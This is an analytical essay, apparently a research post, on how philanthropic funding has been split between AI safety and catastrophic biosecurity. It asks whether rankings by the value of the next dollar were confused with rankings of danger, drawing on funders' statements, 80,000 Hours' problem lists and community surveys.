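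They also worried that a grant might look like an endorsement of a career path they did not yet understand well. Caution about dangerous information also made growth harder. Zabel said that people in the field should sometimes hold back documents even when sharing them seemed harmless, but that too much caution would make recruitment difficult and leave newcomers unsure what to work on.

AI safety already had dedicated organisations that could absorb larger grants, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When someone asked whether similar organisations might appear in biosecurity, Zabel thought it possible, but not in the very short term, and said such an organisation could be very useful.

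She agreed that far more people and money went to biosecurity than to AI safety, but she did not consider biosecurity crowded. She thought the important question was how much biosecurity work applied to the worst events. Her team's early research had found areas that looked neglected, mainly those that would matter only in a global catastrophe, and she compared them with the many easy opportunities still available in AI.

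Zabel's account suggests that in 2018 biosecurity lacked people and organisations more than money, which fits Todd's figures for the following year. That shortage explains the low grants of 2024 less well. By then Coefficient Giving had been building the field for eight years, and in 2023 Founders Pledge had found specialists who said that important work depended on philanthropists. Coefficient Giving doubled its biosecurity grants in 2025 and then doubled them again, which also suggests that good opportunities existed before it funded them. The field could probably have used some of the missing $155 million well, though nobody has shown how much.

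The constraint may have been the funder's own attention. Work on AI had already delayed its search for a biosecurity specialist in 2015, and Zabel spent only about half her time on biosecurity in 2018. A programme with more senior staff might have found or created more organisations to fund. If so, biosecurity lost grants because the funder prioritised AI, even though nobody cut the biosecurity budget.

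### Other longtermist funders

The smaller longtermist funders have favoured AI more strongly than Open Philanthropy did in its early years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that $13.2 million of the $19.9 million the fund gave in 2024 went to AI safety. The bulletin puts the fund's AI safety grants at $35 million in 2025. The fund gave only about $2.5 million to biosecurity in one recent year.

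The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, often to individuals, and its median AI safety grant is about $25,000. AI safety received roughly half of the $20 million the fund distributed in its first several years. By 2024 that share had risen to about three-quarters, or $4 million out of $5.4 million. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022, so adding the two funders' totals would count some money twice.

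The FTX Future Fund briefly seemed likely to increase funding for both causes. It gave AI safety about $32 million in 2022, probably more than any other funder except Open Philanthropy had given the cause in a single year. When the FTX exchange collapsed that November, biosecurity lost money that donors had intended for it, but because of the bankruptcy rather than a preference for AI.

Newer funders have widened AI safety's lead. The bulletin forecasts that Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, will increase its AI safety grants from $30 million in 2025 to $100 million in 2026. It also forecasts that Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academic research, will double its own to $20 million. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, expects to give AI safety $20 million in its first year.

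Work on catastrophic biological risk depends heavily on donors in effective altruism. Philanthropists give about $1 billion a year to biosecurity, according to a rough estimate from early 2024. The largest sums come from the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, and most of the money goes to disease surveillance, vaccines and basic research on infection. Only about 4% is specifically for risks that could threaten civilisation, and donors in effective altruism probably provide more than 80% of that.

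Ordinary biosecurity would therefore be barely affected if Coefficient Giving reduced its grants, but work on the worst pandemics might lose most of its philanthropic support. AI safety depends less on Coefficient Giving, since its other philanthropic funders expect to give more than $750 million in 2026. A cut matters more where nobody else is likely to replace the money. This is a neglectedness argument for biosecurity that is hard to see from the field's total funding.

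### Grants that belong to both causes

Some grants address the danger that AI could help people misuse biology, and a funder can reasonably list them under either cause. Open Philanthropy defined its AI programme to include risks from misuse as well as accidents, so research on preventing this kind of misuse fits there. Early in 2026, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team invited proposals for preventing engineered biological threats and improving the response to them, citing advances in AI as one reason to expect greater risk. Any resulting grants will presumably count as biosecurity.

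The OpenAI Foundation places biosecurity inside its AI resilience programme, so the bulletin counts its biosecurity grants towards AI safety. If the foundation spent a fifth of its expected $250 million on biological threats, the AI safety total would include $50 million that Coefficient Giving might have listed under biosecurity.

How much the classification of grants matters depends on the year. In 2017 to 2019 funding for the two causes was so close that moving $1 million a year from one category to the other would determine which received more. In 2025 Coefficient Giving would have had to reclassify $143 million of AI grants as biosecurity to make the two equal. Philanthropic spending on AI-enabled biological risk was probably between $1 million and $10 million a year in early 2024, and it has probably grown since. But for reclassifying that spending to close the 2025 gap, it would need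 to have grown at least fourteenfold, and Coefficient Giving would need to have made all of the grants and counted them all as AI.

The overlap between AI and biosecurity may help explain why biosecurity grants grew. The programme's current page, as saved by Longterm Wiki, emphasises catastrophic biological risks "from advanced technology". Coefficient Giving announced its funding increases for AI and biosecurity in 2026 under a single title about urgency. If it increased biosecurity funding partly because of progress in AI, then concern about AI has recently brought money into biosecurity.

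The classification also affects any calculation of neglectedness. A donor who scores biosecurity and AI safety separately can count both the danger of AI-enabled pandemics and the money spent preventing them under each cause. When adding up total longtermist spending, though, the donor should count that money only once.

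## Was a verdict on the next dollar mistaken for a ranking of dangers?

Open Philanthropy's grants show where the money went, but not what donors and readers believed about the two dangers. Some people who heard that AI was the top priority may have concluded that engineered pandemics were less likely or would do less harm. That conclusion could be true, but a ranking by the value of the next dollar cannot support it.

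### Four questions

Someone comparing biosecurity with AI safety may want to know any of four things:

- which catastrophe is more likely
- which threatens more expected harm (its probability multiplied by the damage it would do)
- where the next dollar would do the most good
- where a particular organisation should work

The answers can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts. Take two imaginary dangers, a pandemic and a disaster caused by machines.

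| | Pandemic | Machine disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this century | 10% | 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| Expected deaths | 100 million | 50 million |
| Spending on prevention so far | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Share of the danger that doubling this spending would remove | 10% | 5% |
| Expected lives saved by the next $100,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 |

The pandemic is ten times as likely as the AI disaster, and its expected death toll is twice as high. But the next $100,000 saves 25 times as many lives if a donor spends it on the AI disaster, because that field has received only a hundredth as much money.

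A particular organisation might still do more good by working on the pandemic. If its staff are virologists who would be only a fiftieth as effective as others working in the other field, their $100,000 would save 500 lives there and 1,000 in their own field. 80,000 Hours treats personal fit as a separate factor for this reason.

The best use of the next dollar can also change quickly. If spending on preventing an AI disaster rose to $250 million, another $100,000 would save about 1,000 lives in either biosecurity or AI safety, even though more than three-quarters of the original danger from AI would remain.

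Estimates of real dangers also show that ranking by likelihood can give a different order from ranking by severity. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked people at a conference in Oxford how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median answers were as follows.

| | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
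| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Respondents thought both kinds of pandemic were more likely than AI to kill a million people, but that AI was more likely to kill everyone. The figures for AI killing a billion people and killing everyone are the same, which suggests that respondents thought an AI capable of the first would probably do the second. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. For example, they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

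### Sandberg's two rankings

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, later gave AI two different ranks in a blog post, *Best problems to work on?*. He was responding to a table in which 80,000 Hours had scored problems for scale, neglectedness and solvability. He himself suggested improving how societies gather and use information, slowing ageing, and reducing existential risks.

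Sandberg ranked nuclear war first among existential risks because it seemed the most probable of the current dangers, with biotechnology second and AI third. But he added that AI might come first for research groups like his own, which could do something about its neglect "while we figure out better how much priority it truly deserves".

A small research group can do little about the world's nuclear arsenals, but it can add noticeably to a field with few researchers. Its findings can also help others decide whether the field needs more money. Sandberg's institute might put AI first, but a reader who inferred that he thought humanity as a whole should do the same would have been wrong.

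Sandberg's ranking for humanity also reflected timing as well as danger. He thought there was still time to invent solutions in biotechnology before the Collingridge dilemma became serious. The dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control while it is new, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do. He also described biotechnological risk as somewhat neglected. His advice to research groups happened to favour work his own institute was already doing, but his reasoning would apply equally to a group with no stake in the answer.

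### The charge of conflation

A funder works out that its next dollar would do the most good in AI safety and announces that AI is its priority. Other people repeat the announcement without the spending figures behind it. Even if they all repeat the ranking accurately, it eventually reaches someone who has never heard of marginal value and who assumes that experts have compared the dangers and found AI to be the worst.

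Combined scores make this mistake easier. In 2018, 80,000 Hours gave AI a total score of 26, the sum of its scores for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Readers who saw only the total couldn't tell how much of it came from the size of the danger.

The mistake could do harm if government officials made it. A philanthropist can leave pandemics to others because governments already spend billions on them. An official who heard only that pandemics were a lower priority might cut the spending that had made the philanthropist's choice reasonable.

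Judging a danger's size by its neglect would also lead to absurd conclusions as funding changed. Spending on AI safety grew roughly a thousandfold between 2014 and 2026, which greatly reduced the value of the next dollar. Anyone who judged AI a great danger in 2014 because safety work was neglected would have to conclude from the funding in 2026 that the danger had nearly gone.

### "Most pressing" and "biggest"

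In June 2025, 80,000 Hours described its list of the most pressing problems as the issues "where additional people can have the greatest positive impact", which are not necessarily the most urgent ones. It explains on the list that this depends on how society already divides its efforts, and that it would have to "derank" these problems if working on them became common sense. A problem can therefore fall down the list without becoming less dangerous.

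80,000 Hours has been less careful in its titles and introductions. Someone who read only the title of *The world's biggest problems*, a chapter of its 2023 career guide, would expect a ranking by size. The chapter opens with the question of which problems are the "biggest and most neglected", and a few paragraphs later it defines the most pressing problems as those where people can have the greatest impact.

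The current version of the chapter is 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. The new title fits the contents better, but the text still switches between where people should work and how large each danger is. The summary ranks AI risks "highest among the world's most pressing problems", which is a judgment about where to work. Later, the text moves from pandemics to AI with a question about the size of the danger: "But could there be even bigger existential risks facing humanity?"

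The chapter most clearly confuses how dangerous a problem is with where more work would help when it discusses climate change. Barack Obama had called climate change "the global threat of our time", which is a claim about danger. 80,000 Hours presents itself as disagreeing with the view that it is "the world's most pressing existential risk". Most of its answer is about the danger, including evidence that even severe warming would leave most of the Earth habitable. But it also points out that the world spends about $1.6 trillion a year on the climate. That spending is relevant to where someone should work, but it doesn't directly address how large the threat is.

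The list of problems contains two smaller examples. At the end, 80,000 Hours uses the words "Work on the world's biggest challenge" to direct readers to an article. It also recommends several other lists of "pressing global problems", including the Global Challenges Foundation's list of global risks. A list of risks need not consider what people are already doing about them.

At least one outside publication kept the definition. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reprints the list for readers interested in conflict and security. Below the headline, it includes the explanation that large, neglected and solvable problems are where additional people can "usually make the biggest difference".

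These examples show loose wording that could mislead a hurried reader, but they do not show that 80,000 Hours inferred danger from neglect. In the 2023 chapter, it introduced AI as a problem that might be "even more important" than pandemics and also seemed "even more neglected", and it supported the two claims separately. For neglect, it estimated that about 300 people were researching alignment full time, and it considered the field over ten times more neglected than biosecurity. For importance, it compared humans with gorillas, which are stronger but depend on humans for survival, largely because humans are more intelligent.

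The argument that AI is the bigger danger also has gaps. In the current chapter, 80,000 Hours reports that experts see a 40 to 60% chance that the case for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, is broadly correct. That is an estimate of the chance of very rapid change, not disaster. It supports the argument about danger only if people would also probably lose control of such systems or misuse them.

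80,000 Hours also names the four beliefs that most affect its list: advanced AI may arrive soon and transform the world, catastrophic risks matter most because of their scale, future generations count, and it is worth working on problems where success is very uncertain. It thinks that if it rejected all four, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. Neglectedness is not one of the four beliefs, so a reader who assumed that it mainly determined the order would also be mistaken.

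A list that ranks problems by what the next dollar or worker would achieve needs regular updating, because changes in funding could move a problem up or down even if the problem stayed the same. Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has concentrated on advanced AI and has stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to it. It warns that its views on those problems will probably go out of date.

### Did AI lead on risk as well?

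The people who put AI first at Open Philanthropy had separate reasons for thinking that more was at stake in AI, so they didn't need to infer its danger from its neglect. In 2016, Karnofsky called AI an outlier in importance and argued separately that it was neglected. He made the same distinction when choosing between the risks of AI. He was less inclined to work on job losses from automation because he expected them to develop gradually and cause less extreme damage, and also because he thought they were somewhat less neglected than accidents or misuse.

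Importance is not quite the same as danger, however. Karnofsky stressed the gap between the best and worst outcomes of transformative AI, and expected AI progress to be good overall. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was very likely, and had found wide disagreement about the size of the risk. On this reasoning, AI could be the more important cause even if a catastrophic pandemic were more likely than a catastrophic AI accident.

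Claire Zabel compared the two more directly in her 2017 talk. She thought biosecurity was less likely than AI to change the far future for the worse: "Overall it seems like a smaller risk to me." She also said that AI could greatly increase human capabilities if it goes well, while the best outcome in biosecurity is that nothing happens. That possible benefit is a reason to care how AI development goes, but it does not make AI more dangerous.

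Zabel gave this talk to persuade more effective altruists to work on biosecurity. Few of them were doing so, and she saw many projects where they would probably make progress. She could therefore call biological risk the smaller risk and still recommend biosecurity work to people with suitable skills. Ajeya's advice to generalists in 2025 combined the same two judgements.

Zabel gave no probabilities, and her employer had already made AI its largest bet, which may have influenced her opinion. That decision could not have influenced the 2008 conference survey, which took place years before Open Philanthropy compared the two causes. People attending a conference on global catastrophes were hardly typical, but their answers show that some people considered AI the greater extinction risk before any funder's ranking could have led them to that view.

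The defence is weaker for Open Philanthropy in 2015, when its staff rated both dangers "High". But they thought biosecurity offered better opportunities at the time, so they had not yet put AI ahead on either danger or opportunities. By the time Karnofsky gave AI the most senior staff time, he had set out his views on its importance at length. If other people confused the two rankings, the confusion is more likely to have affected their careers, votes and small donations than Open Philanthropy's grants.

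### Counting existing protection twice

Donors can also confuse neglectedness with danger when they calculate the value of the next dollar. Existing work on a problem affects that value in two ways. It reduces the danger, and it often uses up the cheapest ways of reducing it further. Donors should normally count both effects, but they can easily count the first one twice.

Asteroids provide a real example. In his 2014 post, Berger cited an estimate that an asteroid large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had tracked 93% of asteroids this size and found that none would hit in the next few centuries. The untracked 7% left a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per century.

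Berger treated the remaining risk as low and also described the field as more crowded than others because of NASA and a private foundation. He was right on both counts, since less danger remained and a new donor would have to compete with existing funders for ways to reduce it. But lowering the figure of 1 in 100,000 by another 93% to account for NASA's asteroid tracking, to about 1 in 1.4 million, would have been a mistake because it would have counted NASA's work twice.

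Estimates of tractability can introduce the same error. Suppose that doubling the budget would find half of the asteroids that are still untracked. This would remove 50% of the remaining danger, or 3.5% of the original danger. A donor gets the same answer by multiplying 50% by the remaining danger of 1 in 100,000 or 3.5% by the original danger of 1 in 7,000. Mixing the two baselines makes the work look about 14 times less valuable than it is if the donor multiplies 3.5% by 1 in 100,000, or about 14 times more valuable if the donor multiplies 50% by 1 in 7,000.

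Probability estimates for pandemics and AI normally describe the danger that remains after existing efforts to reduce it. When people gave an engineered pandemic a 2% chance of causing extinction, governments were already spending billions on biodefence. A donor can use the 2% to measure importance and the biodefence budget to measure neglectedness. But a donor who first lowers the 2% to 1% because governments are already working on the problem counts the budget twice.

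The size of the double-counting error depends on how much of the danger existing work has removed. If that work has removed a quarter, double counting makes biosecurity look a quarter less valuable than it is, or about 0.25 points lower on the 80,000 Hours scale. If it has removed nine-tenths, biosecurity looks a tenth as valuable as it is, or two points lower. Nobody has measured the share for catastrophic pandemics, but it may be small, since most biodefence money was meant for less severe events.

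With AI, double counting tends to exaggerate the danger. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has probably already considered how few people are working to prevent it. Raising the figure to 15% because the field is neglected would count the same fact again.

In his 2016 argument, Karnofsky used one fact to judge both the size of the danger and how much a donor could reduce it, without counting it twice. He expected AI companies to take precautions that would reduce the danger and also reduce what a donor could do about the danger that remained. He would have counted the precautions twice only if he had lowered his estimate of the danger again because of them.

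### Experts' silence as evidence

A lack of attention from experts can mean that a danger is neglected or that it is not real. The value of that inattention as evidence depends on whether the experts have looked into the question.

Suppose a donor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If experts have studied it, they will probably speak up if it is real. If the chance that they stay silent is 20% when the danger is real and 90% when it is not, their silence should lower the donor's estimate to about 18%. If they have never studied it, they will probably be silent either way. With chances of 85% and 95% instead, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

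When experts are silent about a danger, few people tend to work on it, which makes the next dollar more valuable if the danger is real. Lowering the probability that it is real from 50% to 18% makes the next dollar about a third as valuable, but having a tenth of the spending makes it ten times as valuable. A neglected danger can therefore still be the better choice after a donor has fully allowed for the experts' silence. A donor who doesn't allow for it will be drawn to imaginary dangers, because hardly anyone spends money on them.

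Berger handled this carefully in 2014 in discussing catastrophic risks in general. He suggested that insurers and governments might ignore these risks because people think such disasters very unlikely, and because the future generations who would benefit most from prevention cannot hold today's institutions to account. He called the lack of attention "not dispositive". He thought a philanthropist might find easy opportunities in a neglected field, but only if the risks were "genuinely worthy of concern".

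In a note on the same post, Karnofsky asked whether researchers had good grounds for their inaction on AI. That question roughly separates experts who have studied a danger from those who have not.

The August 2015 cause report on AI handled the evidence less well. It treated the open letter as a reason for concern whether the signatories feared losing control of AI or had never examined the question. But if experts' concern makes a danger more likely to be real, their lack of concern must make it less likely, even if only slightly. Neglect by the people best placed to help makes a real danger worse, because nobody is preparing for it, but it is not evidence that the danger is real. Open Philanthropy's staff came closest to the alleged mistake here, though they did not rely on this argument alone.

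By May 2016, Karnofsky and his staff had learned that most of the researchers they consulted had given the risks little time, so the researchers' earlier silence was weak evidence that the danger was small.

Biosecurity specialists rarely discussed events that would kill more than a million people. Zabel thought this was partly because funding had long been scarce, so researchers tried to make their work look relevant, which was easiest if they studied the small outbreaks and attacks that happen more often. She also thought it was unproductive to discuss some of the worst possibilities in public. If she was right on both counts, the specialists' silence is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

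### What surveys can show

To find out whether people confuse neglect with danger, a researcher would have to ask the same people how dangerous each catastrophe is and where an extra dollar would do the most good. It would be better to run an experiment in which everyone reads the same description of the dangers, but half are also told that philanthropists recently gave AI safety $1 billion. If that half thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than the other half did, and did not explain this by what the money might achieve, they would probably be making this mistake.

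Existing surveys fall well short of this. In one recent edition of the *EA Survey*, a regular survey of effective altruists, about 3,000 people rated different causes, and global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity came out highest. But the organisers asked how far each cause "should be prioritized by EAs", so respondents could have rated AI highly because they thought it was dangerous, neglected, or something effective altruists were well placed to help with.

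In surveys, readers of Less Wrong, an online forum about reasoning with close ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chose the disaster they thought most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100.

| Most likely disaster | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 20.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| AI | 16.5% | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 15.8% |
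| Number of respondents | 1,090 | 1,503 |

Even in a community that discussed AI risk constantly, more people chose an engineered pandemic than AI in both years. Yet according to *2014 Survey Results*, respondents had given an average of $512 to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that teaches reasoning skills, and $62.50 to all other charities concerned with existential risk.

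Respondents may have thought pandemics more likely but believed their money would do more good in AI safety. Other explanations are just as plausible. At least three-quarters of the respondents had given nothing to either group, so a few large donors determined the averages, and those donors may have feared AI most. Readers may also have supported MIRI because they knew its staff, or because they knew of no biosecurity charity that wanted small donations.

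A reader who analyzed 822 responses to the 2011 survey reported, in a comment under *2011 Survey Results*, that people with stronger ties to the forum were more likely to name AI. The reader measured these ties by how long people had been members, how many of the forum's main essays they had read, and how highly other members rated their posts.

Long-standing members may have absorbed the community's priorities and come to see AI as more dangerous because the people around them worked on it. They may also have read the arguments about AI and found them convincing, or joined because they were already worried. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also predates 2016, when 80,000 Hours first put AI at the top of its list, so it cannot show whether that ranking changed anyone's view of the danger.
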